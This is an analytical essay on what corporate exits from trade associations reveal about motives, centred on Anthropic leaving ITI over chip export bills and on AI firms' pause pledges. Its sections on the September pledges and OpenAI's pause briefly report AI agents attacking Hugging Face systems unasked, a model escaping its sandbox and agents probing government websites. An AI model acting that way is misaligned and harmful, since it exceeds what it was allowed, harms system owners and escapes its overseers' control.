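Google left the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) in September 2014. ALEC brings state legislators and companies together to write model bills, so it isn't quite a trade association, but companies help fund it and hope to shape its positions. Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, said in a radio interview that funding ALEC had been a mistake, and that people who denied climate change were "just literally lying". ALEC's chief executive replied that Google had yielded to pressure from left-leaning groups.

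ALEC evidently cared about the accusation. In 2015 its lawyers threatened advocacy groups that had accused it of denying climate change. But it kept opposing federal limits on power plant emissions, so the departures seem to have affected how it described itself more than what it lobbied for.

Google remained in the US Chamber of Commerce. In 2019 *The Guardian* reported that Google had also contributed to several other groups that campaigned against climate measures. Google answered that funding an organization didn't mean endorsing its whole agenda, the same defense Meta offers for its memberships. Schmidt's principle, however, had been that Google shouldn't align itself with such people at all. A legislator would therefore have been wrong to take the ALEC exit as proof of a general policy.

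Unilever left BusinessEurope, the main European business lobby, in the same year. Press reports linked the decision to BusinessEurope's climate lobbying, but Unilever was much quieter about it than Google had been. Four years later, a leaked BusinessEurope memo advised members to welcome higher EU climate targets only as long as they remained a political statement, and to oppose an actual increase. A quiet exit may be sincere, perhaps more so than a loud one, but it puts little pressure on the association.

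### Oil companies since 2019

In April 2019 Shell published a review comparing the climate positions of 19 associations with its own. It found a serious conflict with one, the American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers (AFPM), and decided not to renew its membership. It found smaller conflicts with nine others, including the US Chamber and the American Petroleum Institute (API), and stayed in all of them.

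BP reviewed 30 associations and announced in February 2020 that it would leave three: AFPM, the Western States Petroleum Association and the Western Energy Alliance. It too stayed in API. These reviews are useful to outsiders even when the company decides to stay, because they put each disagreement in writing. They also show that companies leave selectively, since both left the associations they could most easily do without and stayed in API, the industry's most powerful association.

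The French company Total had also left AFPM, and in January 2021 it left API too. It objected that API supported weaker methane rules, belonged to a coalition against subsidies for electric cars, and backed candidates who opposed the Paris Agreement. Ten weeks later API endorsed a price on carbon. That is the closest any of these cases comes to a quick success, but it is hard to credit Total with it, because President Biden took office five days after Total's announcement and BP and Shell were still inside API arguing for a carbon price. In early 2024 AFPM, which had lost all three companies, was advertising against the government's planned limits on car emissions.

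Companies' later returns to an association are harder to track than their departures, because they announce departures to get credit for them and have no such reason to announce a return. Anyone who cites a past resignation as evidence should therefore check the association's latest membership list.

### Anthropic leaves ITI

Anthropic and ITI had long disagreed over chips by the time Anthropic resigned. In September 2025, ITI (2025) wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress to oppose several export measures, including the Chip Security Act. ITI argued that if American chips had to carry tracking, Chinese chipmakers would advertise theirs as "tracking-free" and win customers. It wanted Congress to order a study of tracking instead, and to give the Commerce Department more money to enforce existing rules.

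Three months later, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee nearly the opposite. Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China's Communist Party close the gap in AI. After Dario Amodei met Senator Elizabeth Warren in February 2026, she and a Republican colleague announced a bill to ban the sale of certain AI chips to China, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). ITI continued to argue its side, opposing compulsory tracking in DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* the week before a House committee took up the act.

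In September 2026, ITI asked the House and Senate armed services committees in writing to strip the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act from the annual defense bill. Negotiators had already shortened one review period in the AI OVERWATCH Act from two years to 18 months, but ITI called 18 months "an eternity". The following week, Axios reported that Anthropic supported all three bills and was ending its membership because of ITI's efforts to block them.

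An ITI spokesperson confirmed that Anthropic had left because of the members' consensus against the bills, and added, "Our membership is aligned that these bills undermine the American tech stack". The confirmation is useful evidence because an association under criticism might prefer to blame a budget review. Anthropic's departure also made it easier for ITI to say its members were aligned, since Anthropic was the only known objector.

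Google, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia were still members, but staying is only weak evidence that Google and OpenAI opposed the bills. In its 2025 letter, ITI described its position as the collective opinion of its members and "not the position of any one company". Suppose that 30% of members that truly wanted the three bills would resign over such a letter, as would 5% of those that didn't. A resignation should then raise a legislator's estimate that a member wanted the bills from 50% to 86%, while staying should lower it only to 42%. Either company could settle the matter by saying whether it agreed with the letter.

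### How much Anthropic gave up

ITI gets its members' views heard in Congress. Flynn, for example, testified for ITI in June 2026 before the Senate Banking Committee, whose chairman, Tim Scott, later had to approve the chip measures. But Anthropic could already get hearings and meetings with senators on its own, so a small software company that left ITI would lose much more access than Anthropic.

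Anthropic also gave up an ally in ITI, which had spoken up for it against the Pentagon only months earlier and might be slower to do so for a former member. But TechNet and CCIA had joined ITI in asking the court to suspend the Pentagon's designation, so Anthropic could still hope for help from other associations. The letter suggests that Anthropic never had much influence over ITI's position on chips to begin with.

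The resignation probably annoyed some companies important to Anthropic, including Nvidia, which makes chips it uses, and Google, which is an investor and supplier. But Anthropic had long lobbied openly for export controls, so most of the damage to those relationships came before the resignation.

None of these losses looks large enough to deter an insincere company with a trillion-dollar valuation. The better evidence is that the resignation hurt ITI's case while the fate of the bills was still undecided. American Compass, a conservative policy group that backed the bills, reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act and 42–0 for the Chip Security Act. By mid-July all three bills were due to go into the Senate's version of the defense bill, according to *Tech* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks. But in August Semafor reported that the White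 House opposed them.

The GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their best chips to American customers before selling them in China, got into the Senate's defense bill in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) describes how lawmakers kept it out of the final text that December. ITI's letter in September 2026 was therefore a serious attempt to repeat that result. A company that secretly hoped it would succeed had good reason not to tell Congress that the AI industry was divided.

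It is unclear why Anthropic didn't leave ITI earlier. If it was already a member in September 2025, it paid dues for a year while ITI publicly fought the Chip Security Act. If it joined later, it already knew ITI's position. Anthropic may have hoped to change minds from inside, or thought that ITI's other work justified the dues until the dispute reached a bill that was about to pass. Either way, it tolerated a good deal of lobbying it disagreed with, so a legislator can't assume that Anthropic agrees with an association merely because it hasn't left.

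The resignation was about export controls. It is evidence that Anthropic wanted three bills that restrict what chipmakers and toolmakers may sell, and it says very little about whether Anthropic wants laws that restrict AI developers. On SB 53, the closest comparison, Anthropic wrote a letter of support while TechNet lobbied against the bill. If it was still a member of TechNet, it had the same choice between staying and leaving, and it stayed. That doesn't make the SB 53 endorsement insincere, but Anthropic has not paid this particular price for a safety law. (Its commercial interest in chip controls is a separate matter.)

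### What happened to the three bills

ITI's request had failed by early December. On December 3 Tim Scott signaled support for the chip measures for the first time, which Politico called a "significant endorsement" (quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill. As of December 4 the leaders hadn't released the final text and Congress still had to vote on it, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

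The measures had changed somewhat. According to Faisal, the AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and would give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to align their controls with American ones. Negotiators had softened its servicing rules from an outright ban, so that toolmakers such as the Dutch firm ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China.

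Anthropic's exit probably had little to do with this. The Senate had the bills in its package two months before Anthropic resigned, and the biggest push came two months afterward, in November, when House Speaker Mike Johnson said a consensus was growing in Congress for limits on chip exports. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) connects the shift to allegations involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Anthropic couldn't have foreseen that when it resigned in September. The test of its sincerity is the risk it could see at the time, when ITI still had a fair chance of winning.

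### Other exits by the six developers

Three of the six developers left ALEC in 2014 or shortly afterward. Microsoft stopped paying dues before Google did, and Facebook (now Meta) said after Google's announcement that it was unlikely to renew. All three already had large lobbying operations and several other associations to turn to.

Microsoft also left the Internet Association, a lobby for online companies, in 2021. The association's members had disagreed over antitrust policy, and that December it announced that it would close. It had other troubles, so Microsoft's departure doesn't fully explain the closure, but the case shows that losing a big member can threaten an association in a way that one resignation from a body of 80 companies doesn't.

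Meta may have made a less visible exit from the Chamber of Progress. The company, then called Facebook, was one of the group's corporate backers at its launch in 2021, but Meta's 2025 list of memberships doesn't include the group. The list may be incomplete. Even if Meta did leave, a legislator couldn't infer what it thinks of the group's position on AI from a departure with no date or reason given.

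OpenAI and xAI are younger, and xAI has disclosed so little about its memberships that it could join or leave an association without outsiders noticing. Any of the six could also suspend its dues unnoticed. Of the exits described here, only Anthropic's was over a dispute about AI policy.

### Does leaving silence the moderates?

Nike's argument for staying in the US Chamber deserves to be taken seriously. If the members that dislike an association's position leave, the rest will presumably take a more extreme one. Hirschman likewise worried that the members who care most about an organization's decline, and who would have complained most effectively, may be the first to leave.

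Toenshoff treats an association's position as an average of its members' positions, weighted by each member's effort, so one resignation could shift it considerably. Suppose eight members mildly favor a bill (a score of 1) and each put in one unit of effort. A ninth strongly favors it (2) and puts in 10 units, while a tenth strongly opposes it (−2) and puts in 20. The association's position is about −0.3, close to neutral. If the ninth member resigns, it falls to about −1.1, firm opposition. An association that might have asked for amendments now asks legislators to reject the bill.

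But this assumes that the dissenting member had been moderating the association. In 2025 ITI objected to the Chip Security Act "in its current form" and asked for a study. A year later it wanted Congress to drop that bill and two others from the defense package. Nothing Anthropic said inside ITI as a member can have softened the final request much. A member in that position loses little influence by leaving, and it stops lending its name to the association's requests.

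Staying also makes it hard for outsiders to tell a moderate from a company that finds the association's position convenient, since both can claim to object in private. A company that wants legislators to believe it could ask the association to publish its objection next to the majority's position, as a court publishes a dissenting opinion. Doing so would somewhat weaken the association's authority, which is probably why it would refuse, but a refusal would at least give the member a reason for leaving that outsiders could understand.

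The threat to leave is useful only if members sometimes carry it out. Anthropic's resignation did not change the letter that prompted it, but it may make ITI's staff a little more careful the next time a large AI developer objects to a draft. This benefit would fade if Anthropic came back on the old terms. Once Congress has passed the chip bills, ITI will have less reason to fight over them and Anthropic will have less reason to stay away. If Anthropic then rejoined without any change in how ITI handles dissent, it would have lost only a few months of services and saved the dues for those months.

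## Conviction or commercial interest

Anthropic's resignation from ITI is evidence that it wanted the chip export bills to pass, but not of why it wanted them. Chinese developers compete with Anthropic and need advanced chips, so the company could have wanted the bills even if it cared nothing about China's military. The same doubt applies to any costly signal, and the objection runs roughly like this:

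1. A costly act shows that a company wants an outcome.
2. It doesn't show why the company wants it.
3. Companies can profit from regulation.
4. So a company's costly dissent need not show any concern for the public.

The argument is sound because whether an act separates companies depends on *v*, the amount a company gains or loses through the act's effect on the bill, and both profit and conviction count toward *v*. Suppose one company expects a law to bring it $12 million in extra profit. Another expects to lose $5 million but would give up $17 million to see the public better protected. The law is worth $12 million to each, so both will pay the same price to support it and legislators can't tell them apart.

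But the conclusion is only that costly dissent *need not* show concern for the public. People easily take this to mean that it *does not*, although a company can profit from a law and also believe in it.

### How a company can profit from a rule that costs it money

In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a strategy they called raising rivals' costs. A company can gain from a measure that raises its own costs, as long as the measure hurts its rivals more. Suppose a rule adds $1 to a company's cost per unit and $3 to its rivals', and the market price rises by $2. The company earns $1 more on each unit, so its total profit rises unless it loses a lot of sales.

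In a classic example that reached the US Supreme Court in 1965, a small coal mining company accused large ones of agreeing with the miners' union on high industry-wide wages. The large mines used more machinery and fewer miners per ton, so high wages hurt them less.

In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to describe how people with moral and commercial motives can support the same regulation. Baptists supported laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers liked the same laws because they could sell illegal liquor on Sundays without competition. They didn't need to defend the laws in public because the Baptists were already making a more persuasive argument. Both motives may be present within an AI developer, where a researcher might recommend endorsing a bill because they fear a catastrophe, and a finance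 director might do so because compliance would be expensive for a rival.

The political scientist Amanda Kennard applied this reasoning to climate policy in *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020). A company that would lose money under a climate rule may still back it if its competitors would lose more. Its support depends on how its costs compare with theirs, and could disappear if that changed.

### What an AI developer could gain

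Chip controls would make it harder for Chinese developers to train competing models and might leave more chips for American buyers. They could also reduce competition from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by *The Information*, notes that open models compete with Anthropic's closed ones.

An outright ban on open-weight models would help Anthropic more directly. Amodei denied in July that the company had lobbied for one, as Chen (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities*. The denial is cheap talk, although a leaked document could disprove it.

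However, OpenAI and Google also compete with Chinese developers, and neither left ITI over ITI's opposition to the chip bills. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls. If hindering Chinese rivals were reason enough to fight for the bills, the other American developers should have fought for them too. They may have had offsetting interests, such as good relations with Nvidia, but a purely commercial explanation has to account for why Anthropic's interests differed from theirs.

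Safety laws could help a large developer if compliance takes a larger share of smaller developers' revenue. Suppose a law costs every developer it covers $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with sales of $20 billion and 3.3% for one with sales of $600 million. If the smaller developer raises its prices and loses a tenth of its sales to the larger one, the larger gains $60 million in revenue. If half of that is profit, it makes $30 million, $10 million more than the law costs it. If the smaller developer loses only a twentieth of its sales, the law leaves the larger one $5 million worse off.

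A reputation for safety is also worth money. In his November essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. He says customers sometimes respond in a similar way. He asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that candidates may cite the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Quartz read Amodei's January 2026 essay on AI's dangers as partly "a positioning statement".

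It is less clear that the reputation attracts investors. According to the *Information* report, a director suggested at a closed meeting that Anthropic improve its image by advertising what AI could do for drug discovery. Amodei refused, and the company later ran a World Cup advertisement that opened with gloomy images, including a row of gravestones. One investor said Amodei was more like a religious leader than a chief executive.

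Finally, a company may want a law because the alternative is worse. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that executives at frontier AI companies thought the Trump administration's improvised controls were more damaging than anything President Biden had proposed. A developer that expects the government to interfere anyway may prefer written rules and review by a judge. That would explain much of Anthropic's leaked draft bill without assuming that the company wanted to protect the public or hurt its rivals.

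### The accusation of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to serve itself instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this was normal. Critics of the AI industry suspect that large developers ask for safety rules so that they can help write them and smaller companies will struggle to comply.

OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper called for audits and incident reporting. In *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'*, Nemitz (2026), a former European Commission official, asks whether these proposals would build a "regulatory moat" that only rich incumbents could cross, and contrasts them with the company's opposition to SB 1047. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, gives a related explanation, that public fear of AI has made it untenable for companies to oppose every rule, so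 their next best move is to put themselves "in the driver's seat".

Defenders of safety laws reply that the laws exempt small companies. SB 53, for example, imposes its full duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic endorsed that threshold, whereas a company trying to burden its smaller rivals would have preferred the original $100 million.

Nemitz is suspicious of exemptions too. OpenAI's paper called for stronger controls on certain models alongside a "vibrant ecosystem of less powerful systems", which Nemitz thinks would suit a company that wanted to control the frontier. But it is hard to see the same paper as an attempt both to hurt small developers with paperwork and to exempt them from it. The moat argument works better for medium-sized developers, like the one with $600 million in the example above, which are just large enough for the law to cover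 but small enough for the expense to matter. A legislator could weaken the moat by phasing in the duties as revenue grows.

Another reply is that large companies don't act as if safety laws protect them from competition. Google, Meta and OpenAI objected to SB 1047, and associations funded by the largest technology companies lobbied against SB 53 or for changes to it.

This is a good answer to the claim that companies want strict rules to keep others out, but it doesn't address Kak's point that companies want to shape whatever rules they can't prevent. A company doing that would support regulation in general, oppose the most demanding bills, and ask for weaker evaluators or broader preemption in the rest. Legislators should therefore look for capture in a bill's details, even when the company asking for those details sincerely wants a law.

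### Tests that could separate the motives

Anthropic's strategy makes its conviction unusually hard to tell apart from its commercial interest. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top," in which Anthropic shows that a careful company can succeed and competitors copy its practices. He says this works better if Anthropic is the leading company. On that theory, almost anything that helps Anthropic commercially also helps safety, so most of what the company does would look the same whether it cared more about safety or commercial success.

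A legislator who wants to know a company's motive needs cases in which conviction and profit would lead it to act differently. She could check whether the company supports provisions that burden it more than its rivals, keeps a position when doing so becomes more expensive, and restrains itself when no law requires it to.

The table applies the burden test to several kinds of rule that Anthropic has supported or might support.

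| Rule | Who would lose most | What Anthropic's support reveals about its motive |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Chinese developers and American chipmakers | Little |
| Published safety frameworks | Large developers that don't already publish one | Little |
| Outside evaluators inside each company | Developers that don't already have them | Little, since Anthropic has them |
| Full liability for harm | Developers whose models are powerful and widely used | Something, since Anthropic is one of them |
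| Delays only for models above a set level of capability | Whichever developer is ahead | A good deal, if Anthropic is ahead |

Anthropic's position on liability is its strongest evidence of conviction. It opposed the Illinois bill that would have shielded it from liability, and Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued. That rule would burden other large developers too, so supporting it isn't a perfect test of conviction.

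The last row matters because Amodei now wants speed limits on AI that improves AI. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of a rival. If a law limits every developer to half its present rate of improvement, Anthropic stays ahead and saves money. If the law imposes delays only above a set level of capability, Anthropic reaches that level first and has to wait while the rival catches up. Supporting the second kind would be much better evidence of conviction, so legislators should ask Amodei which kind he means.

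### The Pentagon's designation

The best evidence of Anthropic's persistence is its dispute with the Pentagon. According to an October 2026 account in The Next Web, the dispute began when the company sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

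Courts have disagreed about the government's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) explains that a federal court in California found in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

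Suing the government is weak evidence of conviction, because any company would defend its business. It is stronger evidence that Anthropic kept its restrictions when dropping them might have ended the dispute. A wish to raise rivals' costs can't explain that choice, since the restrictions bound only Anthropic and left its competitors free to take the work. Investor pressure doesn't explain it either. According to the *Information* report, investors complained that Amodei wouldn't listen to experienced technology executives, even about this conflict.

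Anthropic may have kept the restrictions because of its employees. The company depends on researchers who could easily find work elsewhere, so their convictions affect its commercial interests. If enough employees would have resigned over autonomous weapons, dropping the restrictions could have hurt the business more than keeping them. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's public-spirited decisions required substantial sacrifices, but that other considerations left it little choice in several cases, sometimes in ways outsiders couldn't see.

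The dispute concerned how a customer could use Anthropic's product, so it is only indirect evidence of the company's views on laws. But Anthropic kept supporting regulation as its relations with the government worsened. It gave its second $20 million to Public First Action in July, a month after the Commerce Department made it withdraw two models.

### The September pledges

In September 2026 several developers called for AI to advance more slowly. Amodei (2026) started these calls with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which cited two new dangers: AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems at Hugging Face, an AI start-up, without being asked to. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

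The essay set out three steps.

- Each developer gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, who had begun work by November. This is restraint that no law required, and outsiders can verify it. The sacrifice is modest, mainly the risk that an evaluator will report something embarrassing. The other steps depended on other companies or governments, so Anthropic risked little by endorsing them. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting" training, and that a coordinated slowdown needn't sacrifice commercial advantage. If so, supporting a slowdown can't show that Anthropic is willing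 to sacrifice that advantage.

Critics pointed to the commercial benefits of a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Albergotti (2026) argues in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race for the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), reports that a group of subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company for allegedly breaking antitrust law by coordinating the slowdown. Competitors that agree to improve their products more slowly can all save money, whether or not they also make the world safer.

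Altman replied to Amodei the same day. He agreed that pacing was needed, called the evaluators "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay without making similar commitments, so their support was cheap talk.

### OpenAI's training pause

OpenAI then took two more expensive steps. On September 25 it paused training of its most capable models, and three days later it said it wouldn't release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. It had already paused once that summer, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for testing. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had moved resources to safety work at the time.

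No law required either pause, but *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the September one came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. Florida was also trying to bar the company from developing new models without independent safeguards. Commercial interest alone could explain a pause under such pressure. A carmaker with no interest in public safety would still stop selling a car after the authorities saw its brakes fail, because the lawsuits would cost more than the lost sales.

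The pause wasn't automatic, though. Anthropic, Google and Meta had also disclosed incidents, and Lau and colleagues describe OpenAI as going further than the others. OpenAI also said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. But *The New York Times* reported on September 29 that OpenAI's executives had earlier dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. OpenAI therefore showed restraint once the danger was public and restraint was also good business, but apparently not when the warnings were private. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

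Altman also said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in the meantime. A company that can raise that much privately gives up little by delaying its listing.

### The accord of September 29

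The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29. Microsoft did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that under the accord, companies should have internal controls on their models, a team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee them all.

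The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Companies that had funded opposite sides of the election signed the same document, which economists would call pooling, so legislators can infer almost nothing from a signature about what the signer wants.

The accord also gave opponents of legislation something to cite, in a month when Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The text says only that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. But Amodei told reporters that the accord was just "a start", which at least made it harder to present Anthropic's signature as an argument against legislation.

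### The pause commitments Anthropic dropped

Anthropic had once promised more restraint than it showed in September. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, the company committed to pause if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe. Version 3, adopted in February 2026, dropped the unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Nathan Calvin of Encode listed this change among the reasons to doubt the company, along with its deals for $500 billion in computing power and a separate compliance framework with no binding rules for models used internally. Amodei replied that the changes were necessary for flexibility.

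In Fearon's terms, the policy was Anthropic's attempt to tie its hands, but the company had imposed the constraint itself and could remove it. The main penalty for breaking the promise was criticism, which evidently wasn't enough to deter Anthropic once keeping the promise might have meant losing its place among the leading developers.

Anthropic's argument against pausing alone appears in Downes (2026), a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is", but wouldn't bring about the wider deliberation that Anthropic thinks is missing. The argument is serious, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it made the promise and had far less to lose than in 2026.

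A company that doesn't pause on its own might not oppose a law making everyone pause. The invented figures below are for one of two competing developers. It loses business in a slowdown, but an expensive accident becomes less likely.

| | Lost business | Accident losses avoided | Net effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It slows down alone | −$8 billion | +$2 billion | −$6 billion |
| A law makes both slow down | −$2 billion | +$5 billion | +$3 billion |

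This developer will refuse to slow down alone but will sincerely support the law. It can do both without any concern for the public, since the figures include only its own profits. A company that restrains itself without a law has probably shown some conviction, but one that doesn't may still want a law.

The Next Web reported that a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety on November 18, 2026 called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers cited the abandoned pause commitments. More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some were safety researchers and others were accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, so they probably disagreed about what Anthropic should do.

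The statement is a fair reason to doubt that Anthropic will restrain itself. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic doesn't want a law, because a company that can't stop racing on its own has a good reason to want one.

Anthropic's shares began trading the next day and closed 17% higher, according to the Associated Press. Many things move a share price, but evidently investors either weren't paying mainly for a reputation for safety or didn't believe the critics.

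Amodei has answered Calvin with his own list of choices that cost Anthropic money, including strong biological safeguards, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. These three are better examples of restraint than the September pledge, although Anthropic might have been protecting itself from liability or from its own government. The list also includes his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which was mostly talk, and a contribution of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. If that means 5% of all its shares, the gift was worth about $50 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion. The gift doesn't show which laws Anthropic wants. But $50 billion is a lot to pay for a good reputation, so it is some evidence that Anthropic wants more than profit, provided that the company doesn't control how the fund spends the money.

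### Why lasting support may matter more

A legislator trying to pass a bill needs to know whether a company that supports it now will still support it when the industry asks for delays, when regulators write the detailed rules, and when someone proposes repeal. She doesn't need to know whether the company is acting from conviction or commercial interest, because a reporting duty protects the public equally well in either case.

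Conviction isn't always a more reliable basis than commercial interest for a company's continued support of a law. Suppose a company acting from conviction has a 10% chance each year of dropping its support, perhaps because it gets a new chief executive. If a company acting from commercial interest has the same yearly chance of losing the market position that made the law profitable, each has a 66% chance of still supporting the law after four years. If the second company's market position is less secure and the yearly chance of losing it is 30%, its chance of still supporting the law falls to 24%.

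Knowing the motive is useful mainly for predicting what would end the support. If Anthropic backs chip controls because they hinder Chinese competitors, it should keep backing them for as long as those competitors matter. If it backs strict evaluations because it is better prepared for them than its rivals are, its support may fade when those rivals catch up. If the support comes from Amodei's beliefs, it could weaken when he leaves, or when public shareholders question the cost.

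Motive also affects how much a legislator should infer from an endorsement. If a developer supports a law because its rivals would lose more, its support is not evidence that the rivals can bear the cost, so the legislator should ask them directly. She should also read the developer's proposed amendments with particular care.

A legislator can rely less on a company's support by writing the important duties into the law itself. If she leaves them to an agency, she will need the company's support again when the agency writes the rules, and by then the company may have changed its mind.
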